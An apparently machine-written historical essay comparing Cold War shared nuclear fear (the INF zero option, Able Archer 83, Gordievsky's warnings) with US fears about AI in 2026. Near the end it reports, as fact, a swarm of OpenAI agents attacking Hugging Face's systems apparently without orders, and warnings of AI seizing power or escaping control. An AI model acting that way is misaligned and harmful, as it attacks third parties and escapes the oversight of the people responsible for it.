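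Cary, drawing on Spohr, relates that the idea of a zero option had circulated in Bonn's ministries as early as September 1979. Schmidt had wanted NATO to state in the dual-track decision that, in theory, the complete removal of the Soviet missiles would make the Western ones unnecessary. Carter's officials struck out this language because they feared that hopes of disarmament would prevent deployment. Reagan adopted the zero option in November 1981 for almost the opposite reason. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had argued that if Washington gave it a good try and Moscow refused, the Europeans would have no alternative to the new missiles. The administration that adopted Bonn's proposal was therefore comfortable with a Soviet refusal.

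A few days later Brezhnev visited West Germany. Years afterward, Schmidt told the American broadcaster WGBH that the two men had spread out military maps in a small chateau near Bonn. Schmidt's maps showed the German cities that the SS-20s were aimed at, and Brezhnev's showed how far the American missiles would reach into Russia. Schmidt said Brezhnev became angry when his own maps confirmed what Schmidt had been saying for years, and swept them to the floor. The story flatters Schmidt. If it is accurate, he showed the Soviet leader how the dispute looked to a German. But Brezhnev, who was already very ill, did not withdraw any missiles, and the formal negotiations that opened in Geneva on 30 November soon stalled.

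### The failure of 1983 and the treaty of 1987

In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would keep a small, equal number of medium-range missile launchers in Europe, and NATO would give up the Pershing II. Without a European broker, they had found terms that experts on both sides thought acceptable, but both governments rejected them.

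Schmidt lost power that October. His coalition broke up over economic policy, though Cary thinks the missile quarrel within his own party did much to exhaust him. His successor, the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl, won a parliamentary vote on deployment by 286 to 226 on 22 November 1983. Most Social Democrats now opposed the missiles that Schmidt had asked for. Egon Bahr, one of their leading foreign-policy thinkers, said in the debate that the decisive question for him was whether deployment would bring more security or less, and that he was therefore voting no (Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 10/35*). The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks the day after the vote.

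The superpowers did not return to the subject until 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The historian Kieninger credits the agreement to Reagan, Gorbachev and the US secretary of state, George Shultz, and writes that the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

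The treaty was essentially the zero option that Bonn's officials had discussed eight years earlier. Michael Schwelien, one of Schmidt's biographers, credits him with preparing the way for it and says his aim was always disarmament. Cary is more cautious and notes that Schmidt's immediate concern in 1979 was to counter the Soviet missiles. Schmidt's government helped formulate the idea, but he had been out of office for five years when the superpowers accepted it. The treaty also left in place missiles with ranges below 500 kilometres, and those in Central Europe threatened Germans more than anyone else.

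### Where Schmidt's leverage came from

Shared fear explains little of what happened in Moscow. Brezhnev agreed with Schmidt that just starting talks could help steady the world, and Soviet leaders worried that the Pershing II might be used for a surprise attack. But Brzezinski, one of Carter's closest advisers, treated Schmidt's warnings of accidental war as a symptom of German drift, so he did not accept that American conduct might cause such a war. Neither side had obviously become more afraid between May, when Moscow still insisted on a suspension, and July, when it no longer did.

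Trade gave Schmidt a little more leverage. West Germany had been the Soviet Union's biggest Western trading partner for most of the 1970s, and the Moscow visit prepared the way for a huge gas pipeline to Western Europe, according to the Wilson Center's *The Secret Side of Ostpolitik*. Two weeks before the trip, Schmidt had told parliament that closer economic ties would depend partly on defusing the international crises. But both governments wanted the trade regardless, and Schmidt did not make it conditional on a missile offer.

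His place in the alliance mattered more. The United States could not deploy the Pershing II without German consent, and Belgium and the Netherlands were already wavering over their share of the cruise missiles. If Bonn had refused, the plan would probably have collapsed. Brzezinski's worry that a freeze would make deployment impossible in 1983 shows that Washington understood this. Schmidt could hardly threaten to refuse missiles he had asked for, but he didn't need to. His party's doubts and the growing protests made it clear that Germans would accept the missiles only if the United States was seen to negotiate. That leverage was enough to get talks, but Weinberger's reasoning shows that it was limited, because a government that negotiates to secure an ally's consent needs a credible offer more than an agreement.

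Soviet hopes of dividing NATO best explain why Brezhnev made his offer through Schmidt. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had met the American secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, in Vienna in mid-May, and Brezhnev had met the French president in Warsaw a few days later, but neither meeting produced the offer. Brezhnev made it to a West German chancellor who faced an election in three months against an opponent much more hostile to Moscow. In the summer of 1981 he told Willy Brandt, Schmidt's predecessor and still chairman of the Social Democrats, that the United States could do nothing if Europe took a clear position, according to a record published by the Wilson Center (1981). Moscow may also have dropped its demand simply because NATO had ignored it for six months and deployment of the Pershing II was approaching. Schmidt would then have given Brezhnev a convenient occasion for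 a retreat he needed to make anyway.

These Soviet hopes also depended on the deployment needing German consent, since Moscow had little reason to court Bonn unless Bonn could still refuse the missiles. The hopes helped open the talks and then probably helped stall them. As long as hundreds of thousands of West Germans were marching against the missiles, the Soviet Union could hope to stop the deployment without giving up any SS-20s.

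Bonn had much less to bargain with after the vote of November 1983, because the missiles began to arrive within days. It became important again in August 1987, when Moscow demanded that the treaty also cover 72 older Pershing IA missiles, which belonged to West Germany but carried American warheads. Kohl removed one of the last obstacles to the treaty by promising to scrap them once the superpowers had carried out their agreement.

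## The war scare of 1983 and how Washington learned of Soviet fear

In November 1983, shortly before the West German parliament voted to accept the Pershing II, NATO rehearsed the release of its nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. A KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British was reporting at the time that Moscow feared an American surprise attack, and the British government passed his warnings to Washington. Unlike Schmidt, who had openly carried messages to and from Moscow, the British were passing on what the KGB told its own officers. Most of the American analysts who read these reports did not believe the fear was real.

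### Whether Moscow thought it could win

In July 1977 Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who later worked in Reagan's White House, published an article called "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". If he was right, there was little Soviet fear to report. That October he told a Harvard audience that most of Carter's officials were wrong to accept the "theory of mutual destruction", according to Gadecki (1977), in *U.S. Defense*.

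Pipes relied heavily on Soviet military writing, which treated nuclear weapons as a means of winning a war as well as preventing one. The Harvard Crimson's *An Impossible Dream* traces this view to Soviet committees of politicians, officers and scientists, which debated from the mid-1950s whether the side that used nuclear weapons better could expect to win. By 1959 they had decided that nuclear weapons were decisive in modern war, though the article says outsiders know little about how the debate went.

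A government can dread nuclear war while its armed forces plan to win one. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* describes a Soviet belief that striving to survive and win a nuclear war would help to prevent it. Brezhnev publicly called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, and in 1982 he promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Pipes could answer that such public statements prove little about what Soviet leaders believed.

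Better evidence came after the Cold War from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews with former Soviet officers conducted for the Pentagon. One of the officers, General Andrian Danilevich, described a 1972 command exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. When Brezhnev then had to push a button as part of the exercise, he "trembled" and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" (National Security Archive, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, 2009).

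The military never published the results because it thought they would damage morale, and later models were deliberately designed to predict less destruction, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. The party had objected to Malenkov's frankness in 1955 on similar grounds. So the confident writings that Pipes studied came from a system in which officials suppressed the worst estimates.

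Danilevich was recalling events from two decades earlier, and retired Soviet generals had reason to make their old leaders look peaceable. Still, his account fits what other evidence suggests about Brezhnev, and makes it hard to believe that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war without unbearable losses. Pipes was closer to the truth about military planning. A CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025) found that, under Soviet doctrine, delivering the first massed strike offered a potentially war-winning advantage, and that the doctrine was strongly biased towards pre-emption. A frightened government with such a plan might act on a false alarm, so Washington had good reason to find out how frightened Soviet leaders were.

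Washington's belief that Moscow did not fear nuclear war influenced American plans, which in turn gave Moscow another reason for fear. A secret panel that included Paul Nitze had concluded that Moscow had a strategy for fighting a nuclear war. Carter's officials rejected this at first, but a review ordered by Brzezinski reached a similar conclusion, according to an interview recorded by WGBH. In 1980 Carter signed PD-59, a directive on fighting such a war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later noted in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that a Soviet general had interpreted PD-59 as preparation for a pre-emptive American strike.

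### The KGB's watch for a first strike

In May 1981 Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of intelligence officers that the danger of nuclear war was greater than at any time in the Cold War. Andropov then announced a permanent watch for signs that the United States was preparing to attack. The KGB called it RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, the CIA historian Fischer calls it the largest Soviet peacetime intelligence effort. On 17 February 1983, with Andropov now leading the country and Pershing II missiles due in West Germany the following winter, Moscow told its stations abroad that the task had "acquired an especial degree of urgency".

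Officers were told to look for some odd warning signs, including unusually full car parks at government buildings and officials who suddenly left parties. The London station was to report any rise in the price paid for donated blood, although British donors are not paid. Fischer traces this method to June 1941, when Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of the German invasion. He had distrusted secret reports, which an enemy could plant, and preferred signs that nobody would think to fake.

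The watch shows that the Soviet leadership was worried, but not that it expected an attack at any particular moment. *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (Miles, 2020) uses East German and Czechoslovak archives to show that RYaN was unfinished in 1983. It belonged to a KGB research institute, which was trying to build a computer system to analyse the signs, and the KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions had not yet been made. Officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, so their reports could easily appear to confirm what the leadership already feared.

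### Probes, an airliner and a false alarm

American forces gave Soviet commanders real grounds for suspicion. From early 1981 American bombers flew towards Soviet airspace at irregular intervals and turned away at the last minute, in a secret programme meant to unsettle Moscow. In April 1983 Navy aircraft flew mock bombing runs over Zeleny, a fortified island in the Kuril chain. Moscow protested that they had flown 20 miles into Soviet airspace and stayed for up to 20 minutes at a time. According to Fischer, Andropov responded by ordering his forces to shoot down any aircraft found in Soviet airspace.

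On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The Reagan administration called it deliberate mass murder. American intelligence later concluded that the Soviets had probably not known the plane was civilian, but the administration did not change its official position. The Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB told Andropov in a secret memorandum that American intelligence had planned the flight as a provocation.

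Soviet commanders were calmer on 26 September, when a satellite warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Miles takes their reaction as a sign that they did not seriously expect an attack. Torigian (2021) suggests in *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, that the Petrov incident may reveal more about the stability of the superpower standoff than Able Archer does, since the Soviets knew that Able Archer was an exercise.

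### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was the last part of NATO's annual autumn exercises. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany on 4 November and NATO turned first to chemical and then to nuclear weapons. Miles dates the nuclear phase to 7–11 November, while British intelligence dated the whole exercise to 2–11 November. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, disputes the British dates.

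Some features of the exercise were new in 1983. According to a British report quoted by the National Security Archive, NATO changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and messages sent before the exercise moved forces through the stages of alert, though only on paper. According to the Advisory Board's findings, some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*).

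On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness. American intelligence learned only later that Soviet air units in Poland were on alert too, and that their measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the first of these reports on 5 November. When his commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert, Perroots advised waiting because he did not think the evidence was strong enough. In a January 1989 memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known the rest. In 2025, the State Department removed the memorandum from its published history.

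### How close to war?

The Perroots memorandum led the Advisory Board to re-examine the war scare. After more than 75 interviews, the board concluded in its 1990 report that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets and that Washington may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Jones and colleagues call this the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because only the board saw all the American intelligence files. They also list Soviet measures that were hard to explain as done only for show, such as moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them.

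Miles answers that the board knew a great deal about what Americans thought the Soviets believed and much less about what Soviet leaders did believe. His own evidence comes mostly from the other side:

- East German planners knew the script of the exercise in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation.
- The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise, although it had held an emergency meeting about the airliner.
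- Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said that the exercise never came to its attention.
- The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day on which the scenario moved to nuclear use and the danger of a disguised attack should have been greatest.

The last point is less secure than it looks, because the Advisory Board found that most Soviet flights in the area remained suspended until 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Much of the Russian archive also remains closed. But no known document shows that Soviet leaders considered striking first during the exercise, and Miles's account of that week is the more convincing. Danilevich, who had witnessed Brezhnev's distress in 1972, also denied that anyone had believed an attack was imminent in 1983.

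This does not undermine Perroots's worry, which never depended on the Politburo. Soviet commanders had armed aircraft on alert, and a matching American alert would have given them something real to react to. Nor does it undermine the board's other main finding, that Soviet leaders believed the chance of an American first strike was growing. They could have believed this even if they expected no strike that November.

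Andropov's private conversations support this reading. In July 1981 he told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war", and wanted enough military superiority to checkmate Moscow without one. In June 1983 he warned Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the test ban twenty years earlier, that war might come through miscalculation, and called this danger the two countries' "common foe". On Miles's evidence, Andropov met the strict definition of a shared fear better than Mao or Malenkov had, because he feared a war that nobody intended and thought that Moscow's conduct as well as Washington's could cause it.

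### What London knew and what it passed on

Oleg Gordievsky, the British agent in the KGB's London station, smuggled the RYaN instructions of February 1983 out of the Soviet embassy in his pocket. His British handler wondered whether Moscow could be "so out of touch with the real world", according to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of*. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November KGB stations received a flash telegram, which wrongly reported that American bases were on alert and listed preparations for a first strike as one explanation. Nobody has produced a copy of the telegram, so the RYaN instructions are much better evidence of Soviet anxiety than his memory of it.

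The first full British assessment came on 23 March 1984, more than four months after the exercise. It reached no firm conclusion but warned that some Soviet officials might have mistaken Able Archer for a real threat, according to Unredacted's *British Documents Confirm UK Alerted US to Danger of Able Archer 83* (2013). Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher asked for a meeting about it. The record, 10 Downing Street's *Soviet Concern About a Surprise NATO Attack* (1984), quotes the assessment's finding that the evidence seemed to reflect "a disturbing state of mind in the Soviet leadership". In May, Thatcher agreed that officials could give Washington a paper on reducing the risk that Moscow would misread nuclear exercises (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Soviet Union*, 1984).

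Washington had heard some of this before, though accounts differ on how much. Fischer says the British shared Gordievsky's reports as they came in, with details removed to protect him. Miles says only some reached American intelligence and that regular sharing began after Gordievsky defected in 1985. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from October 1983, remembered discussing such reports with Reagan during 1983 and early 1984. Most likely, fragments arrived early and the reasoned case followed in the spring.

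American officials did not welcome the British warning. By the time the British ambassador, Oliver Wright, raised it at the State Department, the department's intelligence bureau had prepared a sceptical briefing meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office was using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles.

The Americans had some reason to be suspicious. Thatcher wanted a milder policy towards Moscow and had argued for one in Washington in September 1983, before Able Archer. According to Fischer, she worried that Reagan's hard line was weakening European support for the missiles. British intelligence sources later told an American journalist that London had used Gordievsky's material to influence the president. American analysts discounted the British warning because London had reason to give it whether or not Moscow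 was frightened, which is the problem Kydd described. London also could not reveal its source, so Washington could not check how much he knew.

In May 1984, and again in August, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that their talk of war was mostly propaganda. Between those two assessments, the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a different view. Casey distinguished Soviet bluster from burdensome measures, such as withdrawing military trucks and troops from the harvest, keeping conscripts longer and turning tractor factories over to tanks, which suggested to him that the concern was genuine. McFarlane recalled that Reagan found the list "really scary", although McFarlane himself still doubted that Moscow could believe in an American attack.

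### Reagan's change of tone

By then Reagan had changed how he spoke about the Soviet Union. In March 1983 he had called it an "evil empire", but in a televised speech on 16 January 1984 he said that avoiding war was the most important interest the two countries had in common. He also imagined an ordinary Soviet couple and an American couple discovering how much they shared.

The British assessment of March 1984 came too late to explain the January speech. Gordievsky's earlier reports might have contributed, because Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack. But McFarlane insisted in 1988 that neither Gordievsky nor the war scare had changed the policy. He said Reagan had always planned to build up American strength first and negotiate later. According to McFarlane, Reagan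 thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which he could not let bother him, or feigning fear to sway him. The diary contradicts this account of Reagan's feelings and is better evidence than a recollection five years later, but it does not contradict what McFarlane said about the plan.

Other factors contributed to Reagan's offer of talks. The first new missiles had arrived in Europe, so he could make the offer without seeming to retreat, and he faced an election in November. He was also horrified by nuclear war himself. In April 1982 he had said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In October 1983 he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about the destruction of a Kansas town, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on his staff who helped to write the January speech, thought that Moscow was nervous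 about the balance of power in five or ten years' time, and not especially nervous about an immediate clash.

Britain probably helped Reagan believe in a Soviet fear that he was already inclined to take seriously, and probably had little to do with the timing of his change. Torigian points out that a belief in the war scare could influence Reagan even if Soviet leaders had never expected an attack that November. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan at one point wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to meet Soviet leaders face to face to find out.

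Thatcher carried messages more openly in December 1984. She hosted Gorbachev, who was not yet the Soviet leader, in England, and six days later told Reagan at Camp David that Gorbachev was a man one could do business with. She also passed on Gorbachev's objections to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which Moscow feared would let the United States strike first without retaliation.

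Gordievsky fled the Soviet Union in July 1985, and in October his full account, with KGB documents, began to circulate among a few American officials. The following month Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva, where they jointly declared "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used those words in 1982 and Brezhnev had said much the same, but the joint endorsement was new. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France together repeated the sentence.

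### Nuclear winter

Scientists also helped both sides see the same danger. In late 1983 five American researchers, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill much of the Northern Hemisphere for months. They called this nuclear winter. Vladimir Aleksandrov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences obtained similar results, and scientists in Washington and Moscow discussed both sets of findings over a satellite link that November.

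If the theory of nuclear winter was right, a country that destroyed its enemy in a first strike would also ruin its own harvests, even if nobody fired back. In the payoff example, both sides would suffer the loss, whoever caused it. Reagan referred to the theory in 1985, and Gorbachev later said that it had influenced him. But Aleksandrov used a version of an American climate model, so his work was weaker confirmation than it appeared, and by 1986 some American scientists were predicting a much milder cooling. Scientists could agree on the danger without either government taking the other's word for it. This made their findings easier to trust than a diplomat's report, but also left them open to revision.

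### When the messenger has an interest

The RYaN instructions and Andropov's warning to Harriman show that Soviet leaders were afraid well before Washington believed it. A rival that does not recognise such fear may keep racing because it thinks the chance that the other side will show restraint is below one half, the threshold in the earlier example. A European broker can try to raise that estimate. Britain had better information than almost any other broker could expect, yet it still struggled to convince Washington, partly because Moscow was also publicly warning of war to stop the missiles, which made its private fear look like part of that campaign.

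Casey's approach was more promising than asking whether the British were sincere, because a government that only wants to look frightened has little reason to take expensive precautions. A broker that can point to such precautions does not need its listener to trust it completely.

The listener also does not have to be certain that the other side's fear is real. The Advisory Board recommended that analysts estimate both how likely an explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that rescheduling an exercise does 1 unit of harm, and that holding it as planned does an expected 100 units if the fear is real. Rescheduling is then worthwhile if the chance of real fear exceeds 1 per cent. After 1983 Perroots suggested moving the annual exercise away from 7 November, when the Soviet revolution holiday made unusual military activity harder to interpret. In 1989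 the superpowers agreed to notify each other of their major strategic exercises, a measure of the kind the British had proposed five years earlier.

Even after Washington learned of Soviet fear, the two sides disagreed about what to do about it. In October 1986, less than a year after the Geneva statement, Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish all their ballistic missiles. They failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Reagan saw SDI as protection against nuclear war, but Gorbachev thought it could make an American first strike possible.

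## What Washington fears from advanced AI

Historians can judge what Brezhnev and Andropov feared because some Soviet files have opened and retired officers have talked. Nobody outside the US government has comparable evidence about Washington's fears of AI in 2026. Outsiders have speeches, social media posts and regulations, and the speeches are weak evidence, especially in an election year. Actions are more informative if they require the government to give something up, as Casey argued about Soviet precautions in 1984.

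American decision-makers talk about five dangers: losing the lead in AI to China, cyberattacks, biological weapons made with AI's help, accidents with military AI, and loss of control over AI. Beijing could share most of these fears, but not the first, because it hopes China will take the lead.

### The White House up to the summer of 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. Three days later he signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", directing officials to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that hindered that leadership.

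On 25 January, Trump spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away". In *America First Meets Safety First*, the AI policy researchers Brundage and Werner (2025) took this as a sign that he knew people could lose control of powerful AI systems. They hoped that a president who liked making deals might make one with China on AI safety.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the dangers in a clear order, opening with a race for global dominance in AI. Further on, it warned that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and other weapons, and it told officials to test for this. It also called for research on controlling AI systems, but mainly because the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The plan did not treat an AI system escaping human control as a catastrophe to prepare for.

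Trump issued a fuller order on AI oversight in June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

### From "hoax" to guardrails and back

In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies called for slower development and more government oversight. Trump first responded on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland, saying that "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would not happen and that he was more concerned about losing the American lead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). But he acknowledged that some regulation might be needed.

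The next day he was much less accommodating. In a series of posts he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he compared the warnings to those about climate change and called himself the "Hoax Buster".

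These posts are poor evidence of what Trump privately believes, because the midterm elections were seven weeks away, AI had become a political liability, and he had staked much of his economic record on it. Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was treating the warnings as an attack on himself, as he had treated the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Mao and the Soviet Central Committee thought showing fear was harmful, so a leader who denies being afraid may still be afraid. But the only sign that Trump is hiding fear is one remark about a rabbit.

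On 24 September, the day of his White House talks with Xi Jinping, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He said China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His officials were already less firm. The two governments had just held their first AI talks since Trump returned to office, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted those talks with his public rejection of guardrails.

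Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, using his preferred name for AI. He had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups it will consult, including consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump had come to see AI as a security problem, but the threat he had in mind could have been China or the technology itself, since Clayton's agencies would deal with both.

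The Republicans lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. Five days later, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said he didn't mind guardrails and was open to working on them with Democrats. He claimed that China had no restrictions of its own, and his one condition was that American rules must not leave the country in "a deep second position", as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). China has in fact regulated public chatbots since 2023.

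On 19 November he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good, and that governments should manage its "bad elements" very carefully. But he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). This need not contradict the interview, because he specified no rule in either. A government could require companies to report dangerous incidents and call that a guardrail rather than robust regulation.

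A day later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This White House has therefore claimed common ground with Beijing more plainly on military accidents than on any other danger that comes from the technology itself.

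Trump changed his mind about guardrails at least twice in ten weeks, but he consistently treated losing the AI race to China as a greater danger than the technology itself. In Ireland, in the "hoax" posts and in the CBS interview, he gave that race as his reason for holding back on regulation.

The administration's actions mostly support the same ranking. A few days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls by renting computing power abroad. Because it could reduce American chipmakers' sales and annoy five friendly governments, it is better evidence of fear than a speech.

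The one exception is the government's temporary ban on one of the more advanced models made by Anthropic, an American company. Trump boasted on 14 September that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The ban is some evidence that the administration feared the model, since a government that cared only about staying ahead of China would be reluctant to ban an American one. But the evidence is weak, because the administration was also quarrelling with Anthropic about other matters.

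### Security agencies and Congress

In their annual threat assessment in March 2025, the US intelligence agencies told Congress that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies' job is to watch foreign governments, so they would probably describe AI largely as a foreign threat even if their analysts were also worried about the technology itself.

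The Pentagon's main public dispute about AI in 2026 was with a supplier, Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and tried to label the company a security risk. The dispute was over who should control military AI. The Pentagon worried that a company might limit what the military could do, not that the models might act on their own.

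Members of Congress have taken both kinds of danger seriously. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make companies submit their most advanced models to government testing, including tests for loss of control. Other members worry more about China. According to Business Standard, they renewed their push for stricter export controls in November 2026, after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had strongly influenced the White House's approach to China and AI, and his departure may strengthen the China hawks.

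Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. That makes AI safety legislation more likely, though they could also tighten export controls. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China while trying to negotiate with it about AI risk.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that provoked Trump. It called for slower development of AI so that safety measures could catch up. ABC News reports that Amodei wanted this because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions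 of dollars of damage.

An attack of this kind is both a cyberattack and a loss of control. Governments that list the two separately may assume that every cyberattack has a human enemy behind it whom they could deter or punish. If AI agents attack without orders, there is nobody to deter, and the next victim could as easily be Chinese as American. Of the dangers Americans now describe, this one comes closest to the shared fear of nuclear war during the Cold War.

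But Amodei also fears China. In January he published a 19,000-word essay that warned of AI systems seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. As Semafor summarised it, democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei wanted to deny China advanced chips to keep it behind. He argued that China was several years behind in making them in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in the years that mattered most (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

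His September essay combined the same two aims. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". The two aims are compatible if the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety and still stay in first place.

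How long the United States could slow down without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. Brundage and Werner wrote in 2025 that Chinese developers tended to match the best American systems within months. They expected export controls to delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it, partly because each further increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. If the lead is only a few months, Amodei's plan would soon need either Chinese restraint or a willingness to fall behind. To get that restraint, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that slowing down was not simply a way to protect an American lead, and the export controls make that harder.

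### The executives who agreed, and those who did not

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, publicly backed Amodei. Altman wrote that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, and that the companies would need the government's help with "international coordination". On 14 September Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI. Some employees went further than their employers. One Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher there estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade.

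Huang, then the head of Nvidia, thought the risks were overblown. When Trump phoned him during an interview at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the warnings were a coordinated operation linked to the election and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

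Both camps had commercial interests. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales, while the large AI companies might gain from rules that smaller or open-source competitors could not afford to follow. Trump asked why business leaders would call for regulation that could bankrupt them, and treated the question as proof of a conspiracy. If the regulation really threatened to bankrupt them, their support for it would be better evidence of sincerity than of conspiracy. Investors do not seem to have expected bankruptcy. Two months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised about $81 billion, a record.

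Altman and Amodei both said they were slowing some of their own work, which is more persuasive than a warning if the slowdown is real and expensive. Kydd's problem still applies to them, because Trump already thought they were exaggerating the danger.

### What the public thinks

ABC News reported that public concern about catastrophic risk was already growing before Xi's visit in September 2026. For several years, Americans had told pollsters they were worried. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61 per cent thought AI could threaten the future of humanity, while 22 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent were unsure. Some of the 61 per cent may have thought the threat possible but extremely unlikely.

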